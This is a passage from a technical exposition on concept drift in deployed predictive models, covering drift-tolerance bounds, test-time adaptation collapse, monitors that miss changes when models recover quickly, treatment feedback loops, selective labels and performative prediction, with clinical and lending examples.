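is smallest when m = √(d/Δ), where it equals 2√(dΔ). The drift that a learner can tolerate is therefore proportional to ε²/d, so halving the target error cuts the tolerable drift to a quarter.

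Helmbold and Long proved this with more care. Their learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest cases in a recent window, and for some constant c it meets the target whenever

$$\Delta \le \frac{c\,\varepsilon^2}{d\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. They also proved that, for linear boundaries with n input features and a target ε below about 13.5%, no learner can guarantee the target if Δ may exceed e⁴ε²/n. With 100 features and a target of 1%, this limit is about one input in 18,000 per case. Slower drift isn't necessarily tolerable, because the true limit may be lower.

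They explain the second result with a water truck on a dusty road. The truck is equally likely to be spraying or empty, and an observer has to predict whether random points on the road are wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry. For the first point behind it, the observer can only guess, because no earlier observation shows whether the truck is spraying. With n trucks on n roads, the observer has to guess n times. A learner likewise has no information about a changed region until it sees a labelled case from there.

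Helmbold and Long note that their result also indicates how often to sample. If an operator labels only one case in a hundred, the rule can change a hundred times as much between labels. In the example above, this raises the lowest error target that the theorem does not rule out from 1% to 10%. The guarantee assumes a fixed input distribution, correct labels and a limit on how much the rule changes at each step, so it does not cover a sudden jump. It also concerns average error, so the best window does not depend on which errors are dangerous. With d = 100 and a rule that changes on one input in a million per case, the rough calculation gives a best window of 10,000 cases.

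Online learning theory can drop the assumption of slow change because it uses a relative standard. Dynamic regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a reference sequence of models u₁, …, u_T, which may change over time:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(f_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(u_t)$$

Herbster and Warmuth published a bound of this kind in 1998. As Kolter and Maloof summarize it, their algorithm does almost as well as the best of n fixed experts on each successive concept, with an extra cost of log n per concept. An exact version is easy to derive for the logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. The learner averages the forecasts of all possible sequences of experts. It gives a sequence with k switches the initial weight

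$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\alpha}{n-1}\right)^{k}(1-\alpha)^{T-1-k}$$

where α is the assumed probability of a switch at each step. The probability that the average assigns to the whole series of outcomes is at least this weight times the probability that the reference sequence assigned. Taking logarithms gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T\le \ln n+k\ln\frac{n-1}{\alpha}+(T-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

For 10 experts, 10,000 cases, 5 switches and α = 0.0005, the bound is about 56, or 0.006 per case. The result holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent chooses.

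The bound on regret does not limit harm. If every expert is bad, the learner can have no regret and still be wrong most of the time. The bound also applies only to the total, so the extra loss can occur all at once. A forecast that gives the actual outcome a probability of only 1% adds 4.6 units of loss. The allowance of 56 permits about a dozen such forecasts in a row where the reference was nearly perfect, and they could all concern the same group of patients. The working definition of safety requires a limit at every moment and for a stated population, which a bound on total regret cannot provide.

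Even this guarantee does not apply to every popular method. Kolter and Maloof point out that Dynamic Weighted Majority, unlike a related algorithm they published in 2005, does not lend itself to formal analysis.

### Late labels

When labels arrive late, an updated model learns an old relationship between inputs and outcomes. A lender that waits 12 months for each outcome and trains on a 12-month window learns from loans that are 12 to 24 months old. If the relationship changed six months ago, none of the training data reflect the change, so even retraining every night won't capture it.

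Adding recent loans to the training data as soon as their outcomes are known creates a bias, because defaults usually become known before repayments. A one-year loan made three months ago may already have defaulted, but a borrower who pays on schedule has nine months to go. A model trained on the resolved loans would overestimate the risk of recent borrowers. A substitute label, such as a missed payment in the first three months, avoids this because the lender can record it for every loan at the same age. It misses borrowers who pay at first and default later, so the lender still needs the final outcomes to check that the substitute predicts them.

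Experiments can hide the delay before true values become available. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), a paper on adapting forecasting models, notes that two well-known methods from 2023 used a protocol that reveals the true values immediately and in full, which later researchers criticized. If a model forecasts the next 24 hours every hour, such a test lets it learn from values that a real operator would not have for another day. In 2017, Gomes and colleagues evaluated their forest with both immediate and delayed labels, and described the delayed evaluation as novel.

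### Forgotten hazards

A window long enough for accurate everyday predictions can be too short for rare dangers. For a hazard that occurs once in 5,000 cases, a window of 10,000 holds two examples on average. The chance that it holds none is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{5000}\right)^{10000}\approx e^{-2}\approx 0.135$$

The window therefore contains no examples about 13.5% of the time, and at most one about 41% of the time. To hold 100 examples on average, it would have to span 500,000 cases, and the model would then adapt extremely slowly to everything else.

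Error-based detectors are unlikely to reveal the loss, because missing every instance of this hazard adds only 0.02 percentage points to a model's error rate.

The usual remedy is rehearsal, which mixes stored old cases into each new training set. Gama and colleagues describe choosing these cases by reservoir sampling, which maintains a uniform random sample of an endless stream. Once the store holds k cases, the i-th case in the stream replaces a random stored case with probability k/i. But a uniform sample preserves the proportions of the stream, so a reservoir of 10,000 cases also holds only two examples of the hazard on average. The operator therefore needs a separate store for known hazards.

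Adding 200 stored hazards to a training window of 10,000 cases raises their share from 0.02% to about 2%. The model will then predict far too high a probability of a hazard unless the operator corrects for the change. Rehearsal is also limited to hazards that have already occurred and been labelled correctly. Stored examples can also become outdated. If a hospital buys a new scanner, old images of a rare tumor may no longer resemble those the new scanner produces.

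### Updates that break working predictions

An update can reduce the number of errors and still do more harm. Suppose an old model makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 test cases and its replacement makes 900, having fixed 400 of the old errors and introduced 300 new ones. Suppose also that 30 of the new errors are missed illnesses, each as harmful as 50 needless follow-up tests, and that the other 270 new errors and all 400 fixed errors are needless tests. The new errors then do as much harm as 1,770 needless tests, while the update prevents only 400.

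The McNemar test, which Gama and colleagues recommend for comparing two classifiers on a stream, uses exactly these counts. With a for the cases that only the old model gets wrong and b for those that only the new one gets wrong, it computes

$$M=\mathrm{sign}(a-b)\,\frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}=\frac{(400-300)^2}{700}\approx 14.3$$

The result exceeds the threshold of 6.635 for 99% confidence, so the new model is more accurate. But the test treats all 700 changed predictions as equally important. An operator who has computed a and b already has the list of newly broken cases and can read it before release.

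New errors can also be more dangerous than old ones because people have adapted to the old model. A nurse who has learned that the model's warnings are unreliable for one type of patient checks those patients by hand. After an update, the warnings may be unreliable for a different type of patient that nobody checks by hand.

Software engineers use regression tests against this kind of failure. The operator keeps a fixed set of important cases and rejects any update that gets one of them wrong. Passing the test is stronger evidence when the set is larger. If a model handles 50 independent examples of a hazard correctly, its failure rate on that hazard could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. With 300 examples, the limit is 1%. Real drift can also make the expected answers obsolete, and the test then blocks correct updates until someone revises those answers.

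A staged release gives the new model a small share of the cases first and expands its use if nothing goes wrong. This limits the number of people affected by defects that show up quickly, but it can fail to reveal that the model misses rare hazards. If a hazard occurs on average once in 5,000 cases and the new model misses it half the time, there is a 37% chance that a first stage of 10,000 cases will include no misses. Each stage also has to last at least as long as the label delay, which is a year for the lender above.

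### Corrupted labels

An adaptive model depends on whoever supplies its labels. Careless staff, a broken recording system or a customer with something to gain can put wrong labels into the training data, and the next update turns them into wrong predictions. Fewer wrong labels are needed if the model adapts quickly by using only a short window of recent cases. Suppose one kind of case makes up 5% of a stream, and the model predicts the most common recent label for it. With a window of 1,000 cases, 26 wrong labels out of 50 reverse the prediction, while with a window of 10,000 it takes 251 out of 500.

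Operators can audit a random sample of labels, limit the influence of any single source, test each update on cases that trusted staff have labelled, and keep earlier versions so they can undo an update. These measures work best against large and sudden corruption. Slow corruption looks like real drift, since both change the observed relationship between inputs and labels. A filter that rejects surprising labels therefore also delays adaptation to real changes, and an earlier version of the model may itself be out of date.

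### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a model on the cases it is currently predicting, without their labels. Many methods minimize entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c$$

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. A prediction of 70% for one class and 30% for another has an entropy of 0.61, while 90% and 10% give 0.33. After each batch of cases, the program adjusts some of the model's parameters to lower the average entropy. This can help when a disturbance, such as blur or fog, has made the model unsure of predictions that are still mostly right. The adjustment then strengthens the correct class.

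The procedure strengthens wrong predictions in the same way. Entropy is also zero, its minimum, if the model assigns every input to a single class with complete confidence, so the objective gives this useless model the same score as a perfect one. As errors accumulate over a long stream, a model can drift toward predicting only a few classes, which researchers call model collapse.

Press and colleagues made this problem prominent in 2023 when they found that nearly all the leading methods they tested eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Their remedy, RDumb, resets the model to its original state at fixed intervals, such as every 1,000 steps, and it equalled or beat the more elaborate methods.

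Three years later, *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compared a wide range of methods on the same benchmark, a long stream of photographs in which one kind of corruption gradually gives way to another. The paper also tested its own method, ASR, which measures how strongly the predictions concentrate on a few classes and resets only the layers nearest the output when that concentration exceeds its running average. It resets more of these layers when the problem looks worse. The table shows accuracy in percent for a standard image classifier. ETA minimizes entropy on selected cases, and ROID also blends the adapted model with the original.

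| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA with RDumb | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with RDumb | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Adaptation can help, and the best methods gained more than 17 points on the easy stream. But of the ten methods that the researchers tested without add-ons, four did worse than the unadapted model on the easy stream and six did worse on the hard one. On the hard stream, ETA eventually stopped predicting any of the ten randomly chosen classes that the researchers tracked. ASR beat RDumb by a wide margin on that stream, but ASR is Lim and colleagues' own method, and they chose its settings on a small part of the hard benchmark. Even at its best, ASR misclassified 78% of the images in the hard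 stream.

A full reset also discards what the model has learned. In another of their tests, this lowered accuracy with RDumb from 36.9% to 34.0% at one change of corruption. Resets triggered by concentrated predictions can be unnecessary, because, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can tell without labels whether a model is collapsing or the stream really does contain more of a few classes. They argue that unnecessary resets usually do no damage, and in their experiment such resets even improved accuracy. Failing to reset when a reset is needed is more serious for safety. If an update makes a model confuse two equally common classes with each other, the shares of predicted classes stay the same and no reset follows.

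Many evaluations cannot reveal long-term collapse. *Tempora* (2026), for example, compares nine methods under time constraints but resets each one between types of corruption. Short tests can still expose large failures. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) reports tests of Tent, an early entropy-minimizing method, with each corruption treated as a separate episode. Tent scored 69.8% on images with altered brightness but only 1.5% on images with added fog, where a later method, EATA, scored 45.6%. An operator who saw only Tent's average of 24.1% would not know that it had failed almost completely in fog.

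These methods use only the inputs, as unlabelled detectors do, so they cannot respond to pure real drift even with careful resets. In the earlier example of the reversed rule, minimizing entropy would increase the confidence of a model that is always wrong. An operator can keep a frozen copy of the original model as a fallback, but needs some labelled cases to tell which model is better.

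## When the system changes the evidence used to check it

Prompt, correctly recorded labels can still mislead an operator. An adaptive model may recover from a change so quickly that a monitor never collects enough errors to raise an alarm. When people act on a model's predictions, they can also change the outcomes that later serve as labels, or prevent anyone from observing those outcomes.

### A race between learning and the alarm

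Minato and colleagues studied how a quick recovery can prevent an alarm. They used an external CUSUM monitor to track the errors of an Adaptive Random Forest of ten trees. In their artificial data, the correct boundary between two classes suddenly moved. The distance it moved determined the error jump Δ, the immediate rise in the error rate before the forest has learned anything new.

If the error rate jumps by Δ and stays high for W cases, the monitor's total rises by about (Δ − δ)W, where δ is its tolerance. With a jump of 0.33 and a tolerance of 0.01, the total rises by 0.32 per case and reaches a threshold of 50 after about 156 cases. If the forest recovers after 80 cases, the total peaks near 26 and then falls.

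A run of bad luck could still push the total over the threshold λ. Minato and colleagues derive a limit on the probability that this happens before the forest recovers. With s₀ for the total at the moment of change,

$$P(\text{alarm before recovery})\le W\exp\left(-\frac{2\,(\lambda-s_0-(\Delta-\delta)W)^2}{W}\right)$$

as long as the expression in the inner brackets is positive. If the total starts at zero and the forest recovers after 80 cases, the probability is below 1 in 30,000. For a recovery after 100 cases the limit is 15%, and for 120 cases it exceeds 1 and gives no information. The formula does not predict how fast a forest will recover, so W has to come from experiments.

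With a threshold of 50 and a jump of 0.33, the monitor detected the change in 0 of 100 runs. To find out why the errors had fallen, the researchers replayed the streams from the moment of change with parts of the forest frozen. Ordinary learning in the surviving trees, which update after every labelled case, accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in extra errors, and the first replacement of a tree accounted for only 0.71%. But the monitor detected the change in 49 of 100 runs when the researchers blocked all replacements, and in 18 when they allowed only the first. Such a small share of the errors probably mattered this much because, without replacements, the total peaked close to the threshold.

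Large changes can be harder to detect than moderate ones. At a threshold of 25, the monitor missed every jump below 0.11 because the signal was too weak. It missed only 8% of jumps near 0.33, but 96% of jumps of 0.50. A bigger jump adds more to the total with each case, but the forest recovers from it much faster, so the total peaked at an average of about 33 for jumps of around 0.2 and only 19 for a jump of 0.50. A threshold of 8 made detection reliable for jumps above 0.15, but caused far too many false alarms on noisy streams.

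The result applies to monitors that accumulate evidence, such as CUSUM, Page-Hinkley and DDM. ADWIN compares averages instead. When it checked after every case, it missed fewer than 5% of jumps above 0.30, but when it checked every 32 cases, the software's default, it missed more than half of the jumps above 0.35, so operators should change that setting. On simulated financial data, ADWIN detected 1,063 of 1,080 changes in the forest's errors, and Page-Hinkley detected none.

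The blind spot has so far appeared only in simulated streams where labels arrive immediately and the model makes few errors before the change. On real recordings of insects, where error rates were already between 16% and 26%, the forest caused too many alarms. Page-Hinkley signalled 86 times for one gradual change, compared with 7 times when it monitored a single tree. Minato and colleagues attribute the extra alarms to unnecessary tree replacements, because a new, barely trained tree makes a burst of errors.

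### Whether a missed alarm matters

If an alarm is only used to trigger retraining, missing it does no harm, because the forest has already adapted. After the largest artificial shift, the adaptive forest reached an accuracy of about 98.5%. A static forest made the same shift easy to detect, but its accuracy was only about 74.5%, a loss few users would accept to get an alarm.

However, errors made before the recovery have already affected people. A rise of 0.33 in the error rate over 80 cases means about 26 extra errors. If those errors are missed illnesses, the hospital needs to find the patients, but without an alarm nobody knows to look for them. An auditor who later reads the alarm log may also conclude that conditions were stable throughout.

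The cause of the change can also go undiagnosed. Suppose a clinic's new software records one illness under the code for another. An adaptive model learns to predict the wrong code, and its measured accuracy recovers because its predictions now match the incorrect records.

An operator can let the live model adapt and still monitor for changes by running a frozen copy in the background and tracking the copy's errors. The copy does not recover after a change, so a cumulative monitor has time to reach its threshold. In the financial simulations, Page-Hinkley detected 913 of the 1,080 changes when it monitored the static forest. The operator has to replace the copy after investigating each alarm, or the copy will keep setting off alarms about a change that the live model has already learned.

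### When successful treatment looks like an error

Suppose a model flags 200 hospital patients as likely to deteriorate. Without extra treatment, 100 of them would, so the model's precision (the share of flagged cases that have the predicted outcome) would be 50%. Doctors treat all 200 and prevent 60 of the deteriorations. The records then show only 40 deteriorations, so the measured precision is 20%, even though the model identified high-risk patients as well as before.

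A drift detector may then signal a failure because the system works. Suppose another 25 patients deteriorate without being flagged. The model's true error count is 125 (100 needless flags and 25 missed patients), but the records show 185, and the apparent error rate rises from 12.5% to 18.5%. A CUSUM with a threshold of 50 and a tolerance of 0.01 would signal after about 1,000 patients. A better treatment would trigger the alarm sooner. If it prevented 90 deteriorations instead of 60, the CUSUM would signal after about 625 patients.

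In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured this bias in simulations where the model's true performance never changed. When the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity (the share of deteriorations it flags) was off by about 40% of the true value, and its measured precision was off by about 65%. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same effect in a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors respond with fluids and drugs and the pressure doesn't drop, the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

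Retraining on such records makes the model underestimate patients' risk without treatment. In the example, patients like those flagged now deteriorate 20% of the time, but only because doctors treat them. If the hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, the retrained model will no longer flag these patients. They will lose the treatment and, once again, 100 of them will deteriorate.

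In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this process with intensive-care records. They trained a model to predict death. Before retraining it, they changed the recorded outcome to survival for 5% of the deaths it had correctly predicted. They also altered 1% of the negative predictions to reflect neglect of patients the model wrongly called safe. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity (the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged) fell from 44% to 27% after one retraining. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the example.

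That drop is large for so few altered labels and may not be typical, because specificity fluctuated widely between updates. The altered labels were also in the evaluation data, so part of the drop may reflect bad labels instead of a worse model. One model can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury, which often precedes death. When half of its correct warnings led to prevention, the training data for a separate mortality model lost 185 of 1,074 deaths, and that model's specificity was 54% instead of 63%.

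The developers of SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland, faced this problem when they built its fourth version. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might have acted on them.

### When a harmful decision looks like a correct prediction

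Suppose instead that the doctors take a flag as a sign that treatment is futile and withhold care they would otherwise have given. If 30 more flagged patients deteriorate as a result, the records will contain 130 deteriorations among 200 flags. The model's measured precision rises from 50% to 65% because its flags led to harm.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of feedback with about 31,000 intensive-care stays. Whenever their model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the simulation changed the patient's label to death, as if doctors had switched to palliative care. The researchers repeatedly updated the model on these labels, each time choosing a threshold that kept the false-positive rate at 20% on the available records. On a test set with correct labels, the false-positive rate kept rising. The AUC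 stayed about the same because the model still ranked patients in nearly the same order.

Updating the model could be worse than leaving it alone. A random forest trained on data up to 1997 and never updated had a higher AUC than one retrained every year with the altered labels. With clean labels, yearly retraining was clearly better than no updates. With the altered labels, methods that learned only from recent data were among the worst, since a short window gives wrong labels more influence.

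Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst-case analysis. In most runs, every false prediction of death became a death in the records, whereas real doctors often disagree with a model. When the simulated doctors followed the model less often, the false-positive rate rose more slowly.

A higher AUC after deployment can itself be a sign of harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple setting in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer, then reserves it for those with the longest survival predicted by a model. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumors respond to it best.

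In a hypothetical example, the two tumor types are equally common, and 70% of patients with slow-growing tumors survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among patients with fast-growing tumors, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 25% without it. Under the new policy, 15 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumors die within six months. This widens the gap in survival between the two groups, which raises the model's AUC from 0.65 to 0.73.

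Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a change in AUC can indicate benefit or harm, depending on whether the predicted outcome is desirable and whether the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Their proof covers a single yes/no feature and an unchanged mix of patients. They also show that, in this setting, a model whose predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment, because it has not changed anyone's outcome.

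### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces to a 2017 paper on bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A defendant jailed before trial cannot miss the court date, so nobody can check a prediction that he would have.

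Suppose a bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default. If it had approved everyone, the default rate would have been between 3.5% and 33.5%, depending on how many of the 300 refused applicants would have defaulted. More data of the same kind cannot narrow this range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact results under two assumptions. Among applicants with the same recorded features, approval must not depend on whether they would repay, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. A strict score cutoff violates the second assumption. A loan officer who acts on something she noticed in an interview may violate the first, because the data do not record what she noticed.

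Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes with estimates, a practice called reject inference. According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), the usual procedures reweight the approved applicants or extrapolate from them. If drift affects only the refused applicants, these estimates will not reflect it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the data include everything relevant. They propose inferring missing labels from decisions on which experts consistently agree. This works if the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice, the inferred labels would reflect it and still be treated as fact.

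Because of selective labels, the bank can count the approved borrowers who default but not the rejected applicants who would have repaid. If a group that the model rejects becomes more likely to repay, a detector that tracks errors will not detect the change. Selective labels can also create the appearance of drift. If the bank relaxes its cutoff and approves another 100 people, 15 of whom default, the observed default rate rises from 5% to 6.25%, although no borrower has behaved differently.

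### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that change their own data. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters θ, the model's performative risk is its expected loss on that distribution:

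$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\left[L(z;\theta)\right]$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again:

$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathrm{PR}(\theta),\qquad \theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\left[L(z;\theta)\right]$$

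An example from the paper, with numbers filled in, shows how the two can differ. Half of a bank's applicants have x = 1 and half have x = −1. The model predicts a default probability of 0.5 + θx. The true probability is 0.5 + 0.1x + 0.3θx, so it depends partly on the prediction itself. Each retraining replaces θ with 0.1 + 0.3θ. Starting from 0.1, θ goes to 0.13, then 0.139, and settles at about 0.143. The model is then stable, and its predictions equal the true probabilities.

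The optimal model for squared error has θ = 0.25. It predicts a 75% chance of default for applicants with x = 1, but under this model 67.5% of them default. The exaggeration reduces the overall loss because it pushes the true probabilities toward 0 or 1, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Under the stable model, only 64.3% of these applicants would default, so the optimal model predicts better on average partly by causing more defaults in the riskier group. A bank that wants to avoid this has to include the harm to borrowers in its loss function.

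Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The constant ε limits how much the data can change when the model's parameters change by a given amount. The constant γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the parameters and the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance to at most about 0.1% of what it was.

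If the condition does not hold, retraining may never settle. The hospital, for example, treats patients whose predicted risk is above 30%. A prediction of 50% leads to treatment, which lowers the recorded risk to 20%. The retrained model then predicts 20%, so treatment stops and the recorded risk returns to 50%. With a hard cutoff, a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in the data, so no finite ε exists.

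Even when retraining converges, the stable model may not be a good one. The theory guarantees that stable and optimal models are close if ε is small relative to γ and the loss does not change too steeply with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that they can be far apart without such conditions. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution. This excludes ordinary drift, so the proof of convergence does not cover a bank whose borrowers are also changing for other reasons.

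### Finding out what would have happened

The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's output for a random group of patients. Their outcomes show how accurate the predictions are when nobody acts on them. Comparing their outcomes with those of the other patients also shows how much the system helps, which the model's accuracy does not measure.

To measure a precision of about 50% to within five percentage points, a hospital would need a random group containing about 384 patients whom the model would have flagged. In the earlier example, about 192 of them would deteriorate, and the treatment they did not receive would have saved about 115 of those. A random group is easiest to justify when a model is new and nobody knows whether it helps. Ansari and colleagues warn that the ethical objection grows once doctors rely on the model and its use becomes the standard of care. Adam and colleagues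 reject randomized decisions because doctors would lose trust in a system that treated similar patients differently. A bank can approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but it loses money on the defaults, and defaulting leaves the borrowers worse off too.

Causal adjustment avoids withholding anything. Ansari and colleagues estimate how many bad outcomes the system prevented and add them back. If the system lowers the overall rate of deterioration by c, and the model flags a share a of all patients, then

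$$\text{true precision}=\text{measured precision}+\frac{c}{a}$$

In the hospital example, 60 prevented cases among 1,000 patients give c = 0.06, and a = 0.2. The formula therefore adds 30 percentage points to the measured 20% and recovers the true 50%. In simulations, the method's estimates were close to the true values.

But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believes that treatment prevented 40 cases when it prevented 60, the corrected precision is 40%. An outdated estimate can be more dangerous. If the treatment becomes less effective and now prevents only 30 cases, 70 flagged patients deteriorate and the measured precision is 35%. Correcting with the old estimate of 60 raises this to 65%, so the model seems to have improved while more patients deteriorate. Estimating the effect from ordinary records also requires assuming that no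 unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which Ansari and colleagues acknowledge nobody can test.

Simpler corrections to the training data are less reliable. The best one in Adam and colleagues' experiments discarded every new case that the model had flagged, which removes most new examples of high-risk patients. Vaid and colleagues tried excluding patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, and separately tried adding a record of that action as an input. Neither restored the lost specificity. Both also require the hospital to record, from the first day of use, when doctors act on a prediction, because it cannot reconstruct this later.

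## Why a detected change does not show whether harm has grown

An operator who relies on a drift detector tends to reason in one of two ways. Either there has been no alarm, so the system is safe, or there was an alarm and the team retrained the model, so the system is safe again. Neither conclusion follows. A detector provides evidence about change, while safety, as defined earlier, concerns the level of harm. Getting from "no alarm" to "safe" takes at least four more premises:

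1. The harm was below the limit during the reference period, the stretch of data that the detector treats as normal.
2. People still use the predictions for the same purpose.
3. Any change that pushes the harm over the limit also moves the quantity that the detector monitors.
4. The detector signals such a change early enough for somebody to act.

After an alarm, safety also depends on whether the repair worked, and adapting the model does not ensure that it did. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested a version of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, that its developers had trained on simulated drift. It did measurably worse than the standard version on three of 14 datasets, and on every dataset with a harmful shift, the shift remained harmful by the same criterion.

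### Drift without extra harm, and harm without drift

Real drift, a change in p(y|x), can leave the amount of harm unchanged. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) gives an example with two classes centered at −2 and 2 on one feature, each with a standard deviation of 1. The share of the second class falls from 70% to 30%. For a case halfway between the centers, the probability of belonging to that class also falls from 70% to 30%, so p(y|x) has changed. But a model that divides the classes at the midpoint misclassifies 2.3% of each class, so its error rate is 2.3% for any mix of the two. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the harm has not changed.

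Harm can grow while the best decision stays the same. Suppose a clinic flags everyone whose risk of an illness exceeds 5%, and the risk in one group rises from 2% to 4%. Neither the clinic nor a retrained model should flag this group, but twice as many ill people in it now go unflagged. According to Gama and colleagues, only changes that affect the prediction decision require adaptation. That is a sensible rule for retraining, but it can miss growing harm of this kind.

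Harm can also become unacceptable without any real drift, for instance when the population moves toward cases that the model handles badly. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use a standard formula that separates this effect from real drift. With Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) for the average loss on input x before and after the change, the risk changes by

$$R_1-R_0=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_0]-\mathbb{E}_0[Z_0]}_{\text{input drift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_1-Z_0]}_{\text{real drift}}$$

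In the earlier example of a classifier that struggles with unusual cases, the error rate rose from 3.8% to 11% when those cases became more common. The first term accounts for the whole 7.2-point rise. The two terms can also cancel out, leaving the error rate unchanged even though both p(x) and p(y|x) have changed.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) further divides the input effect into the part due to harder cases that were already common in training and the part due to cases that were rare or absent. New training data may fix errors on the unfamiliar cases, but the familiar, harder cases may need better inputs.

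Using the same predictions for a new purpose can also increase harm. Suppose a hospital uses a readmission score to decide which discharged patients should get a phone call. A patient with a wrongly low score misses a call. If managers later start using the score to decide whom to send home early, a wrongly low score may lead to a death. At the moment of the switch, the inputs, outcomes and error rate are the same as before. Only the harm function h has changed, and no drift detector monitors h.

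Harm may also have been too high from the start. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues describe such a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Health systems used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for extra help, but it predicted the cost of their care instead of how ill they were. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A detector that took its reference data from this system would have had the disparity built into its baseline.

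*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines the reference data as coming from conditions in which the model is known to perform satisfactorily, a premise that failed here. An operator can avoid relying on this premise by setting a fixed limit. For example, Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their test can warn when accuracy drops below 80%, instead of when it drops a certain amount below its starting level.

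| What happened | Real drift? | Error rate | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of two well-separated classes changed | yes | unchanged | unchanged |
| More cases arrived of a kind the model handles badly | no | rises | rises |
| Staff began using the scores for a riskier decision | no | unchanged | rises |
| The model exceeded the harm limit at release | no | unchanged | too high throughout |

Of these four situations, only the arrival of difficult cases would trigger a detector that tracks the error rate.

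### When the data, the best model and the loss come apart

People usually use drift detectors to decide when to retrain, which assumes that a higher loss means a better model is available. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if the lowest achievable loss stays constant, the model's loss rises exactly when retraining would help. The proof assumes a learning method that finds the best available model when it has enough data. If the lowest achievable loss changes, the model's loss can rise when retraining would not help, or fail to rise when it would.

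In one example, the input is 0 or 1 and the label always equals the input. Then a third of the labels flip at random. The rule "predict the input" goes from no errors to an error rate of one third, but it is still the best rule. An alarm would correctly signal that the model has become less reliable, but retraining would not lower the error rate.

Another example has the opposite problem. Four equally common cases have the inputs −1, 0, 0 and 1 and the labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. A rule that predicts 1 for any input above −0.5 gets one case in four wrong, and no other cutoff does better. The case with input 0 and label 1 then moves to input 0.5. A cutoff of 0.25 would now make no errors, but the old rule still gets one case in four wrong (the paper prints a loss of 1/2, which does not match its figures). Because the old rule's error rate has not changed, it does not show that these errors have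 become avoidable.

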